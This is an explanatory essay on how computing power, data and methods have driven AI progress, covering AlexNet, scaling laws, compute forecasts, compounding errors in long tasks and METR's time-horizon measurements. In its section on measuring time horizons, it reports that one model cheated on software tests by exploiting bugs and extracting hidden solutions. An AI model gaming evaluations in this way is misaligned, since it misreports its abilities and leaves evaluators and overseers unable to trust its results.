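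Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake programs that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Researchers repeatedly build in such knowledge, he wrote, which helps at first but later holds progress back. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computing. Most researchers, he wrote, plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, but within a few years they have much more.

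AlexNet is one of the best examples of Sutton's lesson. Krizhevsky and colleagues draw a similar lesson in their 2017 introduction, writing that learning beats programming on complicated tasks when there is enough data and computation. But they also wrote in their original paper that even 15 million labelled images could not fully define the task, so the network needed a lot of prior knowledge. Its convolutional design supplied some of this knowledge by building in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. This assumption is broad and mostly right, and it means a network needs far fewer weights. AlexNet's success therefore does not show that people can stop building in knowledge, though the most useful knowledge may be the kind that still helps when computers become much faster.

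### Data, methods and video games

AlexNet needed labelled photographs as well as faster chips. Earlier collections of labelled images usually contained tens of thousands. The contest drew its examples from ImageNet, which had more than 15 million photographs from the web. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had labelled them. Nobody had such a collection in 1997, so a network trained on the desktops in the table would have had nothing comparable to learn from. Even with 1.2 million examples, Krizhevsky and colleagues had to create extra ones by cropping and mirroring the photographs, because otherwise the network memorised too much.

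A Google project from the same year used much more hardware. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a personal blog post, describes how the project trained a network on 16,000 processor cores and attributes its progress to the extra computation. The network learned from unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. The combination of labelled photographs and graphics cards proved more influential, although the two projects differed in too many ways to show how much the labels mattered. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls Google's use of many machines "scaling out" and the use of graphics chips "scaling up".

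Better training methods mattered too. In older networks, each unit's output levelled off when its input was very large or very small, so changing its weights had almost no effect. Over many layers, this made learning extremely slow. AlexNet's units output their input if it was positive and zero otherwise. In a test on a smaller network, this change made training six times faster, equivalent to about five years of Moore's Law. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change. They also used dropout, a new technique that switched off random units during training so that the network did not rely too heavily on any of them.

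These improvements multiplied one another's effects. Without graphics cards, training would have taken years, and without enough labelled photographs, the network would have memorised its examples. Crediting hardware with a percentage of AlexNet's success makes little sense, because removing any of several other ingredients could also have ruined it. The experiment with handwritten digits is the best evidence for hardware as a separate cause, because it used an old dataset and an old algorithm, but reading digits is far easier than classifying photographs.

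The hardware also arrived when it did in large part because millions of gamers paid for the development of graphics chips, so researchers could buy a powerful one for $500. In the 2000s there were far too few neural-network researchers to support a chip industry of their own. After 2012 the chips kept improving, largely because designers specialised them further for AI.

In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that, through such accidents, a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which progressed slowly for decades on processors that did one thing at a time and then succeeded on chips built for games. She also discusses capsule networks, an attempt to make networks better at recognising how the parts of an object fit together. They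 run reasonably well on ordinary processors but slowly on AI chips, which are designed mainly to multiply matrices.

A method's success can make the problem worse. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, describes an "algorithmic rut" in which engineers optimise chips and software for existing methods. New methods then run inefficiently, so researchers are less likely to explore them, and engineers have little reason to support them. It is hard to know how much AI has lost this way, because nobody has tested the neglected ideas on hardware designed for them. AlexNet's success showed that neural networks were the best use of the graphics cards available in 2012, but by Hooker's argument, they might not have been the best use of the same number of transistors arranged differently.

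### Predicting AI from hardware

In the imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that even if computing power held AI back, a graph of its growth is not enough to show when human-level AI will arrive. He says the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building intelligent systems, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A graph can predict only the first. The second is hard to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third.

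Yudkowsky also objects to using the brain as a guide. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year a computer first drew 20 watts. Computers use energy differently from brains, and he sees no reason to assume that they must use calculations in the same way. His main target was a 2020 report from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report based its estimates partly on the computing power of brains and put the median date at about 2050. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make.

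The dialogue's imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, called this a misreading. He quoted Moravec's 1988 book, which put the computing power of a brain at 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. AlexNet's two cards, which cost $1,000, already had about a third of that power in 2012. Yet AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories, so roughly enough hardware was not sufficient for human-level AI.

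Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, defended the use of hardware trends in the same comments. He wrote that progress in AI depends on computing power, human research and time. Computing power had grown by many factors of ten and research effort by only a few, and he thought that plausible ways of dividing the credit gave hardware the larger share. Forecasters should therefore pay most attention to hardware, without ignoring the rest. More hardware also improves software, because researchers can run more experiments and develop methods that would be useless on smaller machines.

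Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that older methods could match newer ones with any realistic amount of extra computing power. She asked whether Eliza-style chatbots, which follow simple scripts, could compete with the language model GPT-3 if they ran on larger machines.

Christiano's estimates from chess help explain the disagreement. He estimated that modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 computer chess championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any machine. How much hardware matters relative to software therefore depends on whether the goal is to repeat an old result more cheaply or to achieve something new.

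AlexNet supports Shulman's claim that hardware sets the pace for research, but it also illustrates Yudkowsky's objection. Someone who knew in 1997 that a convolutional network with 60 million weights could recognise photographs might have predicted fairly well when a university could afford to train one. Nobody knew that then, and most vision experts still doubted it shortly before 2012. Hardware trends are most useful once we know roughly how much compute a method needs, and Yudkowsky says we don't know that for human-level AI.

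### After 2012

AlexNet made people willing to increase computing power faster. According to Thompson and colleagues, the compute used in leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Over seven years, that is a factor of ten million, compared with about 11 if compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law. The move to graphics chips does not explain the difference, because AlexNet already used them.

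Most of the increase came from using more chips for longer. Thompson and colleagues compare three image-recognition systems:

| System | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 | 5–6 days | 10–12 |
| ResNeXt-101, 2017 | 8 | over 10 days | over 80 |
| NoisyStudent, 2019 | about 1,000 | 6 days | about 6,000 |

Chip-days rose about 550-fold in seven years. Even if each chip was 100 times faster by 2019, the total increase would be about 55,000-fold, or nearly fivefold a year. Tenfold growth a year therefore seems to describe a few record-breaking systems better than it describes image recognition.

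Some other projects used far more. Thompson and colleagues mention a translation system that took more than two million hours of graphics-chip time and cost millions of dollars. MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) describes a Google project to automate the design of machine-learning software. The project occupied hundreds of graphics chips for two weeks, using up to 800 at once. Renting 800 of these chips from Amazon would have cost about $120,000 a week.

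Before the move to graphics chips, training costs had stayed roughly stable because networks grew no faster than hardware improved. After 2012, costs rose almost as fast as compute because developers had to pay for the additional chips they used. Moore's Law helped make the first experiments cheap enough for a university group with two gaming cards, but most of the later growth in compute came from higher spending.

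## How much compute fewer errors cost

As developers spent more on compute after 2012, their networks made fewer errors. How much compute it takes to reduce errors determines whether step 3 of the hardware argument, that faster machines solve only slightly larger problems, applies to deep learning. If the compute needed grew exponentially with performance, steady doubling of hardware would bring only small, steady gains. Most measurements suggest that it grows polynomially instead, though much faster than n² or n³.

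### The theoretical minimum

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues define performance as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error doubles performance. They first make a rough estimate of the minimum compute this requires. According to statistical theory, a model's error generally falls no faster than the inverse square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Thompson and colleagues also assume that a network needs more weights than examples, which means the number of weights must grow fourfold too. Training compute is proportional to weights times examples, so doubling performance takes at least 16 (2⁴) times as much compute. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

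Reducing errors takes so much computation because deep learning does not require anyone to know in advance which features of the data matter. Thompson and colleagues simulated a quantity that depended on ten factors out of a possible 1,000. A model that used only the right ten needed 15 examples to reach a given accuracy, while a model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, cut the 1,500 examples to 175, but it reduced computation much less than it reduced data.

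### Halving the error on ImageNet

To find out how much compute progress had required, Thompson and colleagues searched 1,058 papers in five areas: image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and the recognition of names in text. Few papers reported how much compute they had used. The best data were for ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet became famous for classifying, where they could compare 51 models.

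A tenfold increase in compute was associated with an error rate about 22% lower. On logarithmic scales, the slope of error rate against compute was −0.11, so compute grew as roughly the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). The table converts these powers into the increase in compute needed to halve the error.

| Power of performance | Increase in compute | Time at one doubling every two years | Time at fivefold growth a year |
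|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 16 times | 8 years | 1.7 years |
| 7 | 128 times | 14 years | 3.0 years |
| 9 (best estimate) | 512 times | 18 years | 3.9 years |
| 13.9 | about 15,000 times | 28 years | 6.0 years |

With a polynomial relationship, every halving of the error rate multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, whether the error falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If compute doubles every two years and the compute needed grows as the ninth power of the inverse error rate, the error rate falls exponentially but slowly, by about 4% of its current value each year.

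When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to their analysis, they found that three years of improved methods reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If methods kept improving at that rate and computing power doubled every two years, the error would halve in less than six years, instead of the 18 it would take with hardware gains alone.

The ninth power refers to the compute a network uses to process an image once, which leaves out how long its developers trained it. For 13 ImageNet models, Thompson and colleagues could estimate the compute of the whole training run from the hardware, which gave roughly the 14th power. The same method gave a power of 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, name recognition and English–French translation. With a 50th power, halving the error would take a million billion times as much compute. But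 error rates in those three areas had barely changed, so the slope of error against compute was close to zero, and a slight change in that slope changes the power a great deal.

An exponential also fits some of the data. Thompson and colleagues define performance as one divided by the error rate. In the exponential they used for forecasts, each increase of one in performance multiplies compute by the same factor, about 14 for ImageNet. Halving the error from 10% to 5% raises performance from 10 to 20, so it requires 14¹⁰, or about 300 billion, times the compute. Halving it again to 2.5% would multiply compute by the square of that number. With the polynomial fitted to the same models, each halving takes about 16,000 times the compute. Yet the exponential accounted for slightly more of the variation than the polynomial in ImageNet training runs (48% against 45%) and in question answering (76%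 against 68%). These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the two formulas measure error on different scales. Thompson and colleagues prefer the polynomial overall but call the exponential plausible.

In July 2022 Thompson and colleagues published a revision that drew on 1,527 papers. It included 80 usable ImageNet models and counted all the operations in each model's training run. The estimated power relating compute to error rose to about 12, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1, so halving the error took roughly 5,000 times the compute. Compute now accounted for 71% of the variation in error.

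Gwern Branwen, in the online discussion *“The Computational Limits of Deep Learning” by Neil C. Thompson*, complains that the first version ignored a dozen earlier studies of scaling. Many such studies build a single type of network in several sizes and compare the errors. In the revision, Thompson and colleagues compare their work with some of these studies and defend using results from the whole field. For a family of networks called NASNet, the single-type method gives a power of only 5.3. Extending that curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than any system had achieved. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the small versions were unusually bad, which would make the benefit of size look larger than it is. EfficientNet, a family close to the best at nearly every size, gave a power of 12.3, almost the same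 as the field as a whole.

### The forecasts

Thompson and colleagues used their formulas to estimate how much compute lower error rates would require. The table shows their polynomial forecasts in both versions, along with the best error rates at the time.

| Task | Best error, 2020 and 2022 | Target | Compute needed, 2020 forecast | Compute needed, 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5%, 9.0% | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
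| ImageNet | 11.5%, 9.0% | 1% | 10³⁷ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP |
| Object detection | 46.7%, 38.7% | 30% | 10³² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Object detection | 46.7%, 38.7% | 10% | 10⁵³ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Name recognition | 6.5%, 5.4% | 2% | 10⁵² FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| Name recognition | 6.5%, 5.4% | 1% | 10⁷⁰ FLOP | 10⁵⁰ FLOP |

By the time of the revision, no system had reached any of these targets or those for question answering, so in that sense the warning held up for two years. But the estimates fell sharply between the two versions. The estimated cost of a 5% error on ImageNet dropped from about $100 billion to about $1 billion, and the estimated compute needed for the first target in object detection fell a billionfold.

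In object detection, for example, the first version's formula implied that reducing the error from 46.7% to 38.7% would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The revision put the compute for 38.7% at about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what the first version had given for 46.7%. Both figures are rounded estimates from formulas, so they can't show that compute fell, but they are hard to reconcile with a 10,000-fold increase. New methods had changed the relationship between compute and error that the forecast assumed would continue.

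Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports that Gabriel Manso, a co-author, estimated that the best ImageNet error rate would reach 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029 if it followed its past trend. Manso doubted that the trend could continue, because training a single model with a 3% error rate might emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

Neither formula includes a minimum error above zero. Some ImageNet photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels, so even a perfect program would be scored as wrong on some of them. An error of 1% may therefore be out of reach however much compute is used.

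### Scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Rosenfeld fitted one to six image datasets and three text datasets. He found that enlarging a network reduces its error along a power law until the amount of data becomes the limit, after which the error levels off. Adding data has the same effect until the network's size becomes the limit. When fitted only to networks with a sixteenth of the weights and an eighth of the examples, his formula predicted the errors of the full-sized networks to within 5% on average for both ImageNet and a dataset of Wikipedia articles.

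Language models made such formulas famous. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found three power laws:

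L = (N₀/N)^0.076 when only the model's size limits it,

L = (D₀/D)^0.095 when only the data limit it, and

L = (C₀/C)^0.050 when only compute limits it.

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The third formula assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between model size and data. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute, because the compute required is a polynomial of degree 20 in 1/L.

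The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of slowing, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. They advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. They favored model size even though the formula for data has the larger exponent because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

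### Dividing compute between size and data

The advice to favour size lasted about two years. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data because even a perfect reader can't always tell which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

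Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. So C ≈ 6ND, and with a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. The third term stays large if developers use all their extra compute to enlarge the model, and the second stays large if they use it all to train on more data. Loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute.

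Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. Hoffmann's group said the results differed because Kaplan's group had planned every training run for the same length, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been, and because many of its models were very small.

DeepMind tested this conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took much less compute to run.

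Later researchers have revised the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data, and its fit was closer to equal growth in model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per weight changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it barely changes when α and β are close. Even with Hoffmann's most unequal estimate, a thousand times the compute would raise the best number of tokens per weight only 1.7-fold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for models that do not write strictly from left to right, though they did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and correspondingly smaller models.

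For C4, a large collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set α and β equal and fitted constants that give

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353.

The table applies this formula to models that divide their compute in the best way. The middle row closely matches Chinchilla.

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Loss above 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.22 | 0.35 |
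| 6 × 10²² | 23 billion | 440 billion | 2.10 | 0.23 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 71 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.02 | 0.15 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 226 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 714 billion | 14 trillion | 1.94 | 0.07 |

In the last row, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 2%. But part of that loss is irreducible, meaning that no model could remove it. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by a third, so halving it takes about 51 times the compute. For language models, the compute needed therefore grows as the 5.7th power of the factor by which the reducible loss falls, which is fairly close to the theoretical minimum of the fourth power. Kaplan's formula gives a much higher power, the 20th, mainly because it counts the irreducible loss as loss that compute could remove.

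Chinchilla's budget was several times larger than the 10²³ FLOP that Thompson and colleagues gave for the best image classifiers in 2022. They left out models that generate text because their study required tasks with exact right and wrong answers. Training compute for leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would pass the 10²⁶ FLOP forecast for a 5% error on ImageNet roughly three years after Chinchilla. Thompson and colleagues expected costs on this scale to be prohibitive, and they were probably right about paying that much for a slightly better image classifier, but developers would pay it for a model that could do many kinds of work.

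### Running out of text

If text ran out at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's third term would stay at 0.08, and even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.95. Developers with enough text could reach the same loss with about 50 times Chinchilla's compute.

If compute grows fivefold a year and developers follow the rule, they need about 2.2 times as much text every year. People write good text far too slowly to keep up. Developers can reuse text, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text. Further repetition helps less and less, until adding compute barely helps.

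Models can write new training text. According to research cited in Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, repeated training on a model's own output can make later models worse, but keeping the original human text in the mixture reduces the damage. Generated text is most useful when a program can check it, as with mathematics and computer code.

Rosenfeld conjectures that some learning method might escape the power law. An engineer can reconstruct a sound perfectly from a finite number of samples if it contains no frequencies above a certain limit. If the patterns in real data are limited in a similar way, a learning method might reach the lowest possible error with a finite number of examples. Nobody has built such a system for language.

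The formulas may also be unreliable far beyond the training runs they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula described the original experiments well, but that when it was fitted to small training runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is still useful for its original purpose, dividing a compute budget between model size and data, but it is less reliable for predicting the loss of a model a thousand times larger than any in the fit.

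### What a lower loss is worth

Researchers who accept the same scaling laws disagree about whether the returns on compute are good. In his 2025 essay "The Scaling Paradox", the philosopher Toby Ord argues that they are very poor, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. He thinks people have mistaken a reliable trend for an efficient one, and that AI has advanced quickly because developers increased their spending so fast.

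The usual reply is that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher are a good test because they used about the same compute. The C4 formula gives Chinchilla a loss about 1% lower than Gopher's, though it is only a rough guide here because the models learned from different text. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

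One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy enough for even a weak model to predict, such as the last word of a common phrase. Harder tokens include the result of a calculation and the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, and predicting those takes something closer to understanding. A model can improve greatly on them while its average loss hardly changes. Small improvements can also add up over long tasks, where a single mistake may ruin the result.

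This reply does not refute Ord's arithmetic. Each additional unit of compute still reduces loss by less than the one before, and no formula predicts how much ability the next reduction will bring. As with Elo ratings in chess, the curve looks flat or steep depending on the scale. The people paying for the compute care about the value of what a model can do, which neither loss nor exam scores measure directly.

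By late 2024 some people thought that scaling had stopped working. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* reports that Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and an influential supporter of scaling, acknowledged to Reuters that the gains from ever larger training runs on text had levelled off. In February 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that about half a trillion dollars had been invested on the premise that scaling would work, and that pure scaling had failed to produce general AI.

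Under a power law, progress levels off if developers add the same amount of compute each time, because each reduction in loss requires a larger increase than the last. Sutskever's and Marcus's remarks therefore do not show that the formulas broke down. The rapid progress since then does not show that training on more text was enough, either. Scores on the research problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 rose steeply, but by then developers were also using reinforcement learning and giving models much longer to reason before they answered. These additions make it hard to test Marcus's claim, which was about pure scaling.

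### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker marks the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model generates its own examples, which avoids the shortage of text. But while a model can learn from every token of ordinary text, an attempt at a hard problem may run to thousands of tokens and yield a single verdict of right or wrong. Ord argued in another 2025 essay that reinforcement learning therefore teaches a model far less per unit of compute. However, that verdict concerns exactly the ability developers want, while much of what a model learns from ordinary text is of little use for the task.

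Avestimehr and colleagues derived a law for systems that search for new knowledge in this way. In their theoretical model, an AI system generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them before it tries again. Suppose the chance of generating the kth easiest discovery is proportional to 1/kˢ, with s greater than 1. The system then needs about kˢ attempts to find it, and by then it has found most of the easier ones too. The total compute needed for K different discoveries therefore grows as Kˢ.

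This relationship is also polynomial. If s were 2, ten times as many discoveries would take 100 times as much compute, and compute that doubled every two years would double the total number of discoveries every four years. Avestimehr and colleagues assume this pattern of difficulty and do not measure s for any real field. They also count a trivial discovery the same as a great one.

It holds only if the system keeps exploring. A system that trains too heavily on its own successes generates more and more similar candidates, and it may never find discoveries it could have made at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that tying each new version to a fixed original model prevents this. People can also help by suggesting directions the system would not have tried.

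Mistakes in checking become more serious as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a new discovery, half of all candidates are wrong, and the checker passes 1% of the wrong ones. For each new discovery, the system accepts about five errors and trains on them too. If new discoveries become ten times rarer, it accepts about 50 for each one. In mathematics, checking proofs in Lean keeps these errors close to zero. Most sciences have no equivalent, so their checks would have to become more reliable as discoveries became harder to find.

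## Long tasks and accumulating errors

Mistakes that escape notice do the most damage in long tasks. Suppose that each step of a task fails with probability e, independently of the others, and that nothing can undo a failure. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If it restarts after each failure, it needs 1/(1 − e)ⁿ attempts on average, where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. The work therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, which makes error accumulation a newer form of premise 1 of the hardware argument.

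### Mistakes and repairs

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, has used the formula to argue that language models are doomed. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, in which n is the number of tokens in an answer and e is the chance that any one token takes it outside the set of correct answers. For a 1,000-token answer to be right half the time, e would have to be about 0.07%. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but he wrote in a thread reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that the problem would remain as long as models generated tokens one at a time.

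The slide assumes that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems fit it, especially when they can check their work and recover from errors. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The model's chance of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

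An agent that can repair its mistakes is much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of spoiling correct work and a 10% chance of repairing spoiled work. After many steps, the chance that the work is correct settles at 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, and more steps don't lower it. If the agent instead makes mistakes at the same 1% rate but repairs nine out of ten, and the tenth is fatal, only 0.1% of steps cause a fatal mistake, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

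*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 was allowed to reason, its accuracy stayed about the same through 100 turns. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't always help, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. LeCun's formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of error, depending on the system.

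### Longer tasks from fewer errors

Even if the formula is right, it does not follow that long tasks will stay out of reach. To find the longest task that a model completes half the time, we set the formula equal to ½ and solve for n:

n = ln(½)/ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e.

The approximation works when e is small, because ln(1 − e) is then close to −e. An error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and 0.5% allows 138, so halving the error rate doubles the feasible length. This holds for any required success rate, since changing the success rate only replaces 0.69 with another constant.

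Now suppose that errors fall as a power of compute, as the reducible loss of language models does, so that e = c × C^(−a) for some constants c and a. Then

n ≈ (0.69/c) × C^a.

The feasible task length is proportional to compute raised to the power a. If compute doubles every T years, the feasible length doubles every T/a years, so it grows exponentially with time. In the search problems of the original argument, each doubling of compute added only a fixed amount to the feasible problem size n, because each unit of size always multiplied the work by the same factor. In a long task, each extra step multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1/(1 − e), where e is the error rate per step, but better training lowers e and moves this factor closer to 1.

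The growth rate of the feasible length depends on a. If the error per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the C4 formula, a would be about 1/5.7. The feasible length would then double only every two and a half years, even with compute growing fivefold a year. Measured progress has been much faster, partly because training methods have improved too.

### Measuring time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. It rates a model by its time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about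 four hours.

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and relies on experts' estimates where it has no good timings. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

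where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for newcomers to the project, who take longer than people who already know the code.

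In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The table shows its estimates for five models, followed by later estimates for two more. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
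| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The January estimates for the newest models are probably somewhat too high. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

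The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the starting year. According to METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days (about seven months) from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. On the original suite, the horizon doubled every 109 days from 2024.

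The estimates become much less certain near the top of the range. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take at least eight hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has only five tasks that long.

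Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that this model exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions more often than any other public model METR had tested. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not consider any of the values reliable.

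METR (2026) relied on five other tasks for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It updated its time-horizon work on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

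Ordinary work is full of such judgements, and METR's tasks mostly leave them out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the sample of people as small and biased. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures published by OpenAI showing that by November 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than about three hours, far below the 16 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly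 between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### Is the error rate constant?

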